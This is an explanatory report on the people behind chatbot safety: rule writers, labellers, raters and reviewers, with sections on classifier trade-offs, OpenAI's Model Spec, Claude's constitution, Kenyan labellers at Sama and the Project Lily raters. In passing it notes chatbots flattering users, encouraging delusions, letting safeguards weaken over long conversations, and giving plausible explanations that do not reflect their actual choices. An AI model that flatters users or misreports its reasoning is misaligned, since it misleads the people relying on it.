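# Human moderators and labellers in chatbot safety: who they are, how few they are, and what their work can and cannot catch

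## Who works on a chatbot's safety, and at what stage

A chatbot is a program that answers people's messages in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, which is software that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. The American company OpenAI makes the best-known chatbot, ChatGPT, which has more than 900 million users according to Cox (2026), *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic makes the chatbot Claude.

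Nobody at the company reads a chatbot's answer before it reaches the user. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) points out that companies built these products to show text immediately, so they rely heavily on automated moderation, and no human moderators are involved while the model writes. People work earlier or later, and their judgement enters at each of the four stages described in OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025): pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from text; post-training, in which it learns to give helpful answers; evaluation before release; and monitoring after release.

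### Five kinds of work

Rule writers decide what the model should say or refuse and what users may do with it. These rules usually fill more than one document. OpenAI, for example, has a Model Spec for the model and Usage Policies for users. Anthropic's Safeguards team writes the Usage Policy and advises the staff who train the model, according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

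Labellers sort text or images into categories such as "violent" or "allowed", so that software can learn from the examples. Many work for outsourcing firms hired by AI companies. FlowingData's *Manual removal of harmful text to train AI models* (2023) quotes the journalist Billy Perrigo's account in *Time* of how OpenAI used this method for ChatGPT, giving software labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse so that it could learn to detect them in new text. In a statement to *Time* that PC Gamer's *To make an AI chat bot behave* reproduces, OpenAI said that sorting harmful material also helped to keep violent and sexual content out of the training data.

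Raters score or rank the chatbot's own answers for use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of post-training. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a user who has not slept for two nights and announces that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. The model drafts two answers, one that shares his excitement and one that explains that going without sleep is dangerous and suggests rest. Raters prefer the second. A separate program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which answer a rater would favour. Further training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high predicted scores, so the raters' preferences also shape answers to messages that no rater has seen.

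Some raters are specialists. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 answers for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Others are contractors. Cox found that hundreds of them read real users' messages, and sometimes whole conversations, and rate and criticise the replies, partly to make ChatGPT less flattering and less likely to present itself as human. Raters may well read a desperate conversation, but unlike moderators, they are there to grade the answer, and they do not see the user's name.

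In red teaming, testers try to provoke failures before the public can. Outside experts on terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health help Anthropic try difficult prompts on the model and compare the output with the rules. Before the 2024 American election, Anthropic did such testing with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, to examine when Claude might give outdated voting information. Anthropic then added a banner that sent users to an authoritative source.

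Reviewers, also called moderators, read live users' conversations after a flag or a report and decide how to respond. OpenAI's job advertisement *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* describes the senior end of this work, which involves handling urgent cases across all kinds of harm around the clock, in rotating shifts that include nights and holidays. Another OpenAI advertisement, *User Safety & Risk Operations Analyst, Global Response*, is for a post in Dublin building the procedures for labelling, user reports, appeals and escalations with "Vendor teams", which suggests that outside companies do some of the work. OpenAI has "thousands and thousands of contractors" improving its models, according to 404 Media, but a "tiny group" reading chats, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

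Rule writers, labellers and testers do most of their work before release, although companies revise the rules and collect new labels afterwards. Reviewers work only after release. Raters' work belongs to both stages, since those in Cox's investigation read conversations with a model already in use to improve its later answers.

### The path of one message

Suppose a user types "By Monday they will all be sorry." It could be a line from a short story, a grumble about colleagues, a threat or a hint of suicide.

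The model starts its answer, with some replies already made more likely than others by its training. Meanwhile, software called a classifier scores the message for the chance that it belongs to each of several categories, for example 0.6 for violence, 0.3 for self-harm and 0.01 for harassment. The company sets a threshold for each category, and a score above it flags the conversation as possibly breaking a rule or showing danger. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each a version of Claude built to detect one type of harm. They have to handle trillions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process and produce, and that volume is enough to justify using software for the first reading. Flags also come from users' reports and from hash-matching, which compares an uploaded image with a database of known abuse images.

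Some consequences are immediate and involve no human. Anthropic can give Claude extra instructions during a conversation or, in a few cases, stop it from answering. OpenAI blocks answers that its classifiers identify as contrary to the model's safety training, and it can move a conversation that shows signs of acute distress to a model better suited to handle it.

The flagged conversation then joins a queue for human review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the fullest account of this review. A trained reviewer looks at the message, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because software may detect a worrying signal without identifying the user's intent. If earlier messages show that the user is drafting a crime novel, the reviewer dismisses the flag.

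The company may warn or ban a user who has broken a rule. OpenAI handles warnings with an automated system that counts each account's violations and can cut off repeat offenders. Human reviewers typically identify the violations that may lead to a ban, according to OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, which European Union law required and covers most of 2024. A banned user can generally appeal, and a person reads the appeal.

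The last possibility is escalation, which means passing the case to someone with more authority or outside the company. When a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI first investigates it more deeply using structured criteria. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. It applies this test with some flexibility because a person planning violence may never type out the target, the means and the date.

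OpenAI handles danger to the user differently. In August 2025 it said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. It has since introduced ways to alert people close to the user. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes a small trained team that reviews a teenager's conversation when the software detects possible self-harm, and contacts the parents if it finds signs of acute distress. Adults can name a friend or relative in advance, under a process described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). When the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that the contact may be notified, and reviewers read the case. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short notice without any of the chat's text. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour.

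### How to measure a classifier

Every step after a flag depends on how well the software chose what to flag. This is measured by precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that are flagged). In practice, both depend on the base rate, which is how common real cases are.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. For illustration, the table applies that rate to 100,000 conversations, although OpenAI's figure counts users, and adds a hypothetical classifier.

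| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Harmless conversations | 1,080 | 98,770 | 99,850 |
| Total | 1,200 | 98,800 | 100,000 |

The classifier finds 120 of the 150 real cases, so its recall is 80%. It wrongly flags only about 1% of harmless conversations, but there are so many of these that they make up 1,080 of the 1,200 flagged conversations, so its precision is only 10%. Its overall accuracy of almost 99% is close to useless as a measure, because software that never flagged anything would score 99.85%.

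If the company raises the threshold, the classifier might flag 300 conversations, of which 90 are real. Precision would rise to 30% and reviewers would have a quarter as much to read, but recall would drop to 60% and the number of people missed would double from 30 to 60. OpenAI acknowledges the same trade-off and compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. At that base rate, the classifier in the table would flag roughly 1,090 conversations to find 8 of 10 real cases, a precision below 1%.

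The table also depends on knowing which cases are real, and the people who decide that do not always agree. Inter-rater agreement measures how often two people who judge the same item give the same answer. For example, if two reviewers read 100 conversations and reach the same verdict on 74, their agreement is 74%. Two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's answers on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable, OpenAI found agreement of 71% to 77%. Deciding whether a stranger is in danger is a different task from grading answers, and there is no obvious reason to think it is easier.

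### Why a chat is unlike a public post

Chatbot safety work takes much of its vocabulary, and some of its methods, from social media. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) describes social media moderation as mainly removing harmful content, labelling it or limiting its spread, through software and human review. This approach depends on an audience, because readers of a public post can report it, and removing it protects people who have not yet seen it.

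A private chat has one reader, the user. ChatGPT lets users report content, but the user may be in no state to do so or may be the one planning harm. Deleting the text afterwards protects hardly anyone, since the user has already read it. These older methods still suit the public parts of the product, where OpenAI can disable the link to a shared conversation or remove a customised version of ChatGPT from its online store.

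Moderating a chatbot also differs from moderating a social network, where users write the harmful text. Chatbots have to moderate "the content they produce themselves", as *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) puts it. When a chatbot encourages a delusion, the remedy has to be a change to the model or the product rather than a ban on the user.

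Moderators can often judge a post by itself, but harm in a chat can build up over weeks of messages that each look harmless. The chatbot's safeguards may also weaken as a conversation goes on. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safety training. The signs can also be spread across conversations. A user might hint at suicidal intent in one, then in the next ask a question that is alarming only to someone who knows about the first. A classifier that scores single messages will tend to miss these patterns, as will a reviewer who sees only the flagged excerpt.

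### Acting afterwards and designing beforehand

Research on social media distinguishes reactive moderation, which deals with harmful content once it exists, from proactive moderation, which tries to prevent it, for instance by prompting users to reconsider before they post. *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025) places existing practices along that spectrum. For chatbots, the corresponding terms are after-the-fact moderation and safety design. After-the-fact moderation means finding a harmful conversation and acting on it once it has taken place. This includes banning users, calling the police and notifying a trusted contact, even if the notice goes out within an hour.

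Safety design covers choices about the model and the product that change what happens during the conversation, for every user. Examples include training a model to refuse instructions for self-harm and giving users who appear to be under 18 a version with stricter limits by default. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a more recent example. A model writes short factual notes about signs of danger in earlier conversations, the company keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them when a later request would otherwise look innocent. The company's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announced measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help, alongside a new detection tool.

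The two approaches can use the same classifier, since one score can steer the answer now and send the conversation to a reviewer later. But a reviewer will never see the 30 people in the table above whom the classifier missed. A model that answers those people well still helps them, provided it does not depend on the same classifier to notice them. A reviewer, however, can weigh a whole history and telephone the police.

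Outsiders can check little of this directly. The conversations are private and the companies hold the records, so most evidence comes from what companies choose or are obliged to publish, what workers leak, and what lawsuits reveal. Independent research started late. A 2025 survey of chatbot harms in Psychiatric Times called its evidence "necessarily anecdotal" because nobody had monitored such harms systematically. Health surveys of workers, experiments on human judgement and outside tests of the products fill some of the gaps.

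## Company documents: who writes the rules and how they become labels

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI published the first version in May 2024 and explains the latest revision, of 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. That revision groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also dropped most of its rules on style, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) on the technology site The Next Web.

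The five values often conflict, though few people would object to any of them. OpenAI handles conflicts mainly by ranking instructions by their source, which it calls the chain of command. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) has five levels. Root rules, such as the one against helping to build a bomb, come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them. System rules also come from OpenAI but can vary, for instance with the user's age. Instructions from developers (the businesses that build products on the model) rank third, and instructions from users rank fourth. Guidelines rank last, and the model may drop them based on context alone. For example, a user who asks it to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

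In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the hierarchy basically unchanged. He objected, though, that OpenAI now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm when it explains what root rules are for.

OpenAI illustrates many rules with a pair of answers, one acceptable and one not. In an example from the 2025 version, a user mentions feeling a little lonely tonight. The acceptable answer is sympathetic and offers to talk about it or about something else. In the unacceptable one, the chatbot says it wishes it could hold the user and calls them "so special to me". The example is in a root-level section on protecting people's ties to the real world, so a user cannot switch the rule off by asking for a more devoted companion.

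The Usage Policies are separate from the Spec, so the staff who decide how the model should reply to a message about self-harm may not be the staff who decide whether the message should go to a reviewer.

Anthropic's main document for Claude is less like a rulebook. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and character that the company wants the model to have. It is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it directly in training, according to a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference.

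This difference matters for labelling because a trait such as good judgement is harder to check in a single answer than compliance with a precise rule. OpenAI wants its rules to be precise enough that two readers would agree on whether an answer follows them. Anthropic keeps many of its specific prohibitions in its Usage Policy. Microsoft also published a rulebook in September 2026.

### Who holds the pen

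OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives no team size but says that "dozens of people have directly contributed text". Anyone at the company can comment or propose a change. Staff from departments including research, product, safety, policy and legal give input, and a broad group of them approves the final text. OpenAI describes much of the writing as translation, in which the drafters simplify existing work on safety and behaviour and make it more consistent. This suggests that people outside the drafting group make many of the important decisions before anyone edits the Spec.

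Two OpenAI teams have been especially involved in this work. The model behaviour team is responsible for the chatbot's tone, and two of its members, Joanne Jang and Laurentia Romaniuk, presented the 2025 version to the press. Jang worried that few people would have time to absorb such a long document. Andrea Vallone led the model policy team and helped shape how ChatGPT responds to users in a mental health crisis. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* reported in November 2025 that she would leave at the end of the year and that OpenAI had hired a full-time psychiatrist in March 2025. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company consulted more than 170 outside mental health experts for its October 2025 model update.

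Anthropic is more specific about who wrote *Claude's constitution*, which influences Claude's answers to everyone who uses it. The online edition names Amanda Askell, Anthropic's head of personality alignment, as the primary author and credits her with most of the text. It credits Joe Carlsmith with significant parts of many sections. The other named authors are Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky, alongside "several Claude models" and many unnamed contributors. External reviewers also gave feedback.

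Anthropic expects to keep revising the constitution. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz would like the company to commit to at least consulting Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about any change, and to saying so publicly if it overrules either of them. That would still be a modest safeguard, since Askell works for Anthropic and the model is its product.

### From a rule to a label

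A sentence such as "do not encourage self-harm" is too vague to apply to millions of messages. To train or test a classifier, a company needs a definition that different people, or different programs, will apply in the same way. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes how the company developed such definitions with GPT-4, its best model at the time. The procedure had six parts:

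1. Policy experts draft the rule.
2. They expand it into a labelling guide, which defines the categories and explains the exceptions.
3. They choose a small number of examples and label these themselves. OpenAI calls the result a "golden set".
4. GPT-4 receives the guide and labels the same examples without the experts' answers.
5. The experts look at every disagreement, ask GPT-4 to explain its label, and rewrite whatever was ambiguous. They repeat the fourth and fifth parts until they are satisfied.
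6. The finished guide goes into use for mass labelling. To save money, the company can train a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels and use that as the classifier.

In the older method, people did the second round of labelling. They needed time to learn each new version of the guide, and they interpreted it differently from one another. OpenAI estimated that using GPT-4 cut the cycle from months to hours.

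Lilian Weng, Vik Goel and Vallone wrote the post, and in it they thank five other people, including Dave Willner, who had been OpenAI's head of trust and safety. Before that, he had built the teams that wrote the community guidelines at Facebook and Airbnb, according to the Integrity Institute's podcast episode *GPT4*. So at least some of the expertise in writing chatbot rules came directly from social media.

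This procedure is good at finding unclear wording, but it cannot show whether the policy allows and prohibits the right content. If GPT-4's labels match the experts' on every example, the experts know only that it can reproduce their judgements on that set, which is small and may not contain the unusual cases that cause trouble later. GPT-4's explanations may help an expert notice an ambiguous phrase, but they are not fully reliable, because a model can produce a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice.

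### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to label messages that suggest a risk of self-harm. The three messages and three wordings below are invented. "Yes" means the message gets the label.

| Message | Wording 1: the message mentions suicide or deliberate injury | Wording 2: the user expresses, directly or indirectly, a wish to die or be injured | Wording 3: as wording 2, or the user seems to hold a false belief that puts them in physical danger |
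|---|---|---|---|
| "The narrator of my novel takes her own life. Can you make her last letter sadder?" | Yes | No | No |
| "I'd like to fall asleep and not have to wake up." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "I have been chosen, so the cold can't hurt me. I'm sleeping outside from tonight." | No | No | Yes |

Wording 1 is about a topic, so it covers the novelist but misses the second user, who never mentions suicide. If the experts applied the label to the second message in their golden set, but the model read the wording literally and didn't apply it, the experts would see the problem when they compared the results. They might then switch to wording 2, which is about what the user wants.

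That fixes the first two labels but creates new disputes. An exhausted parent of a newborn could write the second message and mean only that they need a long rest. The experts could tell labellers in the guide to apply the label unless the rest of the conversation gives a harmless explanation, but then labellers would have to see that conversation. The first message has the opposite problem, since a user might present their own farewell letter as a character's.

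Wording 3 is the first to cover the third user, who does not want to be hurt and believes they can't be. It resembles a change OpenAI made on 27 October 2025, when, according to its *Model Release Notes*, it extended the Spec's section on self-harm to signs of delusions and mania. The company added examples in which the model acknowledges a user's feelings without reinforcing an unfounded belief.

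Each broader wording will cover more messages from people in danger but also more harmless ones, so recall tends to rise while precision falls. The label also does not determine the reply. A chatbot might reasonably help the novelist with her letter, and it should answer the second user with care whether or not a classifier flags the message.

OpenAI usually aims for the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. But it released a model with new training on mental and emotional distress on 3 October, more than three weeks before it published the revised wording. The public rule seems to have recorded a decision that the company had already put into practice.

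### How the work has changed since 2023

OpenAI's later documents give more detail about testing the chatbot's answers than about labelling users' messages. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested its models with difficult prompts for each principle, produced by combining model-written text with expert review. In March 2026 the company released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. Anthropic uses versions of Claude for classification. In these examples, models produce or process most of the text, while people write the rules and check selected results.

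The choice of examples therefore matters a great deal, because a few of them have to show where the line is. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that its examples usually involve a hard prompt near an important boundary. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the October revision is that many of the new examples are too easy, because several considerations point to the same answer and neither a reader nor a model learns what to do when they conflict. If he is right, these examples would also make poor test items, since any sensible labeller would get them right, even one who had misunderstood the rule.

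### From many labellers to a few writers

In ordinary RLHF, the model learns the company's values from a very large number of choices made by raters. Nobody has to write down the pattern in those choices, so the pattern is hard to inspect or correct.

In 2022, Anthropic introduced an alternative called Constitutional AI. In the original version, a model drafts an answer to a difficult prompt, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it. Anthropic trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human ratings of harmlessness in the reinforcement learning that follows. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's 2023 explanation of the original version, argues that explicit values are easier to understand and adjust than values the model picks up from large-scale human feedback.

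OpenAI published a related method, rule-based rewards, in 2024. Staff break a desired kind of answer into simple true-or-false statements, such as "the refusal contains a brief apology" or "the answer judges the user". A model checks each statement, and the results contribute to the reward during training. When the policy changes, staff can edit the statements instead of commissioning a large new set of ratings.

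Both methods give more influence to the people who write the principles and less to those who would have rated the answers. OpenAI's work with GPT-4 had a similar effect on labelling. Weng, then the company's head of safety systems, said in Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator?* (2023) that "you don't need to recruit a large group of human moderators for this". Semafor expected the method to drastically reduce the number of moderators, although OpenAI had found that experienced ones still did better than GPT-4.

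That forecast has only partly come true. OpenAI still had thousands of contractors in 2026, including the hundreds who rate real conversations. Model-written feedback has replaced some human judgements, but companies have also found new work for raters, such as marking down flattery. The documents are much stronger evidence of a change in who defines acceptable behaviour than of a fall in the number of workers.

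With this shift, fewer people have to read descriptions of abuse all day. But if the guide is badly worded, a model can apply the same error to every message, and the error is harder to notice because the labels are consistent. When a labeller misreads a guide, the mistake affects one batch of labels, and a colleague may notice the inconsistency. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that models may also bring biases from their training, and recommended that people keep monitoring the results.

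### Asking the public

Few people write the rules, but OpenAI accepts comments on the Spec through feedback forms and has changed it in response to public criticism. In August 2025 it published a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, part of a project called collective alignment. Participants judged answers to questions on which people's values differ, and OpenAI compared their views with the Spec. The participants largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they did not. In the September 2025 release notes, OpenAI attributes several improvements to this process.

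A survey of this kind can show where the views of the company's staff differ from ordinary opinion. It is less useful for a rule on self-harm because, at OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%, a random sample of 1,000 users would include only one or two people who show explicit signs of suicidal intent. Participants also had no binding vote, since OpenAI chose the questions and decided which changes to make. The company again asked for disagreements when it released the October 2026 version.

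### Between the text and the behaviour

OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and its March 2026 account gives several reasons. Training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. No training process can cover every situation that hundreds of millions of users will create. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in new situations. The company's own tests show compliance improving from one model to the next, though a little of that improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules.

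The Spec is therefore strong evidence of what OpenAI intends, and outsiders can hold the company to it. When ChatGPT tells a lonely user that it wishes it could hold them, anyone can point to the text and call the answer a fault. But the Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions, which largely make up a labelling guide. An outsider can read the rule on self-harm and still not know how a labeller would have classified any of the three messages in the table.

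A public rulebook also cannot show how much influence its writers have when a product is due for release. Gizmodo, citing a New York Times investigation, reported that OpenAI's model behaviour team had set up a chat channel to discuss flattery before the company released a version of GPT-4o, and that the company decided performance metrics were more important.

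## Reporting and worker testimony: who labels and reads the chats, and on what terms

AI companies publish far more about their rules than about the people who apply them. Perrigo (2023) noted in the TIME investigation *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that OpenAI does not name the outsourcing firms it works with. Most of what outsiders know about pay, targets and contracts comes from leaked documents and from workers who talk to journalists, often anonymously.

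A payslip or contract is good evidence of what one employer paid and demanded. Testimony adds what documents leave out, such as whether workers could attend the counselling their employer offered. Neither shows how common an arrangement is. The people who talk to reporters are not a random sample, since they are likely to be angrier and less dependent on the job than those who keep quiet.

### OpenAI's labellers in Kenya

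The best-documented case began in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, when OpenAI started sending tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama. Sama is a San Francisco company that employs people in Kenya, Uganda and India to label data for technology firms. Some passages described child sexual abuse, murder, torture, suicide or self-harm in graphic detail. Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents from the two companies, including payslips, and interviewed four of the Kenyan workers.

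OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Around three dozen workers worked in three teams, one for each subject. OpenAI used their labels for ChatGPT's detector of toxic content and for filtering training data.

This was a small amount of labour for such a widely used product. The contracts set an hourly rate of $12.50, so $200,000 would buy 16,000 hours, about what eight full-time employees work in a year.

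The $12.50 went to Sama, and the workers received much less. Most of them were agents, the most junior labellers. According to three employees, an agent earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month (about $170), a monthly bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit, and commission for accuracy and speed. After tax, this came to at least $1.32 an hour, or up to $1.44 for an agent who exceeded every target. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' labels, could take home up to $2 an hour.

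Sama gave Perrigo higher figures, from $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs paid the most. It added that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. That is a fair point against treating the whole difference as profit. But Sama's own lowest figure is still slightly below $1.52, which was the minimum hourly wage for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time. (Kenya has no universal minimum wage, and the comparison is rough because Sama's figure is after tax.)

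OpenAI seems to have known little about these wages. It told TheWrap, an entertainment news site, that it believed it was paying Sama's contractors $12.50 an hour, which Richard Mathenge, one of the labellers, disputed. OpenAI told Perrigo that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support, and that OpenAI had set no productivity targets. OpenAI may have been sincere about not knowing the wages, but it chose to have another company handle the payroll.

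The workers and Sama also disagreed about the pace. Three employees said that Sama expected them to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. The passages ranged from around 100 words to well over 1,000. A labeller who took no breaks would have had almost eight minutes for each passage at Sama's figure, but a little over two at the workers' highest figure. Most people take about four minutes to read 1,000 words. At the fastest pace, labellers would have had to skim the longer passages or make up the time on the shorter ones, so the dispute matters for the quality of the labels.

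Perrigo found that in March 2022 a labeller asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label an explicit story as sexual violence. The story began with a rape but later became ambiguous about consent. The document in which she asked contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment. Labellers who get no answer to such a question have to guess, and the classifier learns from their guesses.

At least two of the low-paid workers, Mathenge and Naftali Wambalo, had university degrees. Sama first gave Mathenge images from self-driving cars to label, then moved him to OpenAI's texts when that project ended. Wambalo, whose degree is in mathematics, described similar work to the American television programme *60 Minutes*. Citizen Digital's *Kenyans who trained OpenAI models decry low pay, poor working conditions* retells his account and that of a woman called Fasica, who said she had applied for a translation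 job but ended up reviewing graphic material. If these accounts are accurate, some workers did not choose this kind of work when they applied.

Wambalo said the pay was $2 an hour before tax, but Perrigo reports that senior labellers took home at most $2 an hour after tax. Perrigo's figure is better supported because he had the payslips. Sama told *60 Minutes* that its pay was fair for the region, and OpenAI and Meta, another Sama client, said they were committed to fair wages and access to counselling.

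### Why the contracts ended early

Sama cancelled its work for OpenAI in February 2022 and delivered the last labels in March, eight months before the contracts were due to end.

Sama blamed a separate project, a pilot begun that month in which it collected sexual and violent images for OpenAI, apparently for a purpose unrelated to ChatGPT. It delivered a sample of 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50. According to a billing document, some were in OpenAI's internal category for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had sent instructions mentioning illegal categories only after the work began, and that its East African team had objected at once. Sama ended the pilot, cancelled all its other work for OpenAI and dismissed staff who had not properly vetted the request.

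OpenAI said it had never intended to collect images of child abuse and that there had been a miscommunication. It also said it had not opened the files, so it could not confirm what they contained.

Four employees told Perrigo that managers gave another reason for leaving the OpenAI project: a TIME investigation into Sama's work for Facebook, in which moderators viewed executions, rape and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. Three days after the article appeared on 14 February, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work". The timing makes bad publicity a plausible cause, but the image pilot took place in the same month, so the dates don't show which mattered more. Perrigo also attributes the cancellation to how traumatic the work was.

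Managers told the labellers that Sama no longer wanted to expose them to such material. One recalled replying that the work was how they provided for their families. Most moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. OpenAI never paid the full $200,000 and said the contracts were worth about $150,000.

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all work with sensitive content, including a $3.9 million contract with Facebook, and cut about 200 jobs in Nairobi. Companies such as OpenAI still needed labels, so a supplier that withdrew could protect its own employees while the same kind of work went elsewhere.

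### Project Lily

The Sama labellers read text that OpenAI had collected, much of it seemingly from the darker parts of the internet. The contractors in Project Lily, whom OpenAI calls prompt reviewers, read what ChatGPT's users write. Cox revealed the project in September 2026, using leaked internal documents and real prompts.

Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) summarises the leaked instructions. The rater first checks whether ChatGPT has answered the prompt, then assesses its style, including condescension, flattery, emojis and too much "AI-speak". The rules also prohibit the chatbot from presenting itself as a person. It may write that it found information, but it may not introduce an opinion with "as a chef" or claim to know what an experience feels like.

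These criteria resemble the public Model Spec's rules on false intimacy, and are an example of how such rules shape the model through hundreds of small judgements. The raters ignore factual errors unless they are obvious. They also work separately from the teams that look for threats of violence or self-harm, so the size of this workforce is weak evidence of OpenAI's capacity to help a user in danger.

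One rater called the job "very rote" and said that the instructions keep changing and often contradict one another. The criteria can conflict, for example, when a user asks what the chatbot thinks of a poor business plan. A rater worried about flattery may prefer the blunter answer, while one worried about condescension may prefer the gentler one. If the guide does not rank the two concerns, each rater will decide alone, and the reward model will learn from a mixture of both preferences.

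The job paid more than $50 an hour. *I Work in Hollywood*, a television worker's first-person account, describes a very similar one at $52 an hour. The writer, who has an English degree from Cambridge, passed a background check and became a "generalist", a grade below the experts. The first task was to read a conversation between a user and a leading chatbot and judge it a success or a failure, using a "bible" of rules for how the assistant should respond. Five people sat in a video call all day to help confused newcomers. The prompts were often sad, and some users asked whether their feelings were justified.

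### What the privacy filter can miss

Project Lily's raters do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. This summary can show what the person has used the chatbot for and where in the world they may live, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). Raters may need some of this to judge a personalised answer, but it also makes the person easier to identify.

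OpenAI uses software to remove personal information from conversations before the raters see them. It has released a version of this software, called Privacy Filter, for anyone to use. According to OpenAI's announcement, the filter looks for eight kinds of detail: private individuals' names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It scans the text once and replaces each match with a placeholder.

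On a standard test, the filter found 98% of the personal details (its recall), and 94% of what it marked was really personal (its precision). These rates are per detail, and many conversations contain several details. If a conversation contains ten, and the filter has an independent 2% chance of missing each, there is an 18% chance that it will miss at least one. Real errors are probably not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

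Performance also depends on the kind of text. In one OpenAI experiment with specialised material, the filter's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 54% to 96% after the company trained it on some examples from that field. OpenAI uses a version adapted to its own needs, which may do better on chats than the public one.

OpenAI has acknowledged that the filter has particular trouble with short conversations. It is supposed to hide private people's names but leave public information visible, and a two-line message may not show whether "Jordan" is the user's brother, a basketball player or a country.

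Even a filter that made no mistakes on its eight categories would leave many people recognisable, and OpenAI says that Privacy Filter "is not an anonymization tool". Someone might write, "I'm the only vet on our island, and my husband doesn't know I'm pregnant." The sentence has no name, address or number in it, but anyone from the island would know who wrote it.

### Whether users know

A person who works with the prompts told Cox that most users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users about this. The company did not answer, and pointed to a help page only after he had published the story, according to Constantin.

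OpenAI discloses on at least one page, a help article on consumer data, that authorised staff and "trusted service providers" may see users' content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support, to handle legal matters, or, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. It says it logs all access and requires privacy training. It also advises people not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review.

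A user could easily miss this help article. Someone looking for an explanation of training would naturally turn to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The March 2026 version says that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations and describes how to opt out, but it does not mention that people may read those conversations. The help article's phrase "a limited number" also gives little idea of a workforce in the hundreds.

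Opting out covers only the last of the four reasons, so staff can still open a conversation when they investigate abuse. Temporary chats are similar in part, since OpenAI does not use them for training but may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Business accounts are outside the system unless their owners choose to share data. These settings protect some people's privacy, but they also mean that OpenAI learns what a good answer looks like mainly from consumers who left the default setting on, who may not be the people with the most sensitive problems.

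In mid-September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

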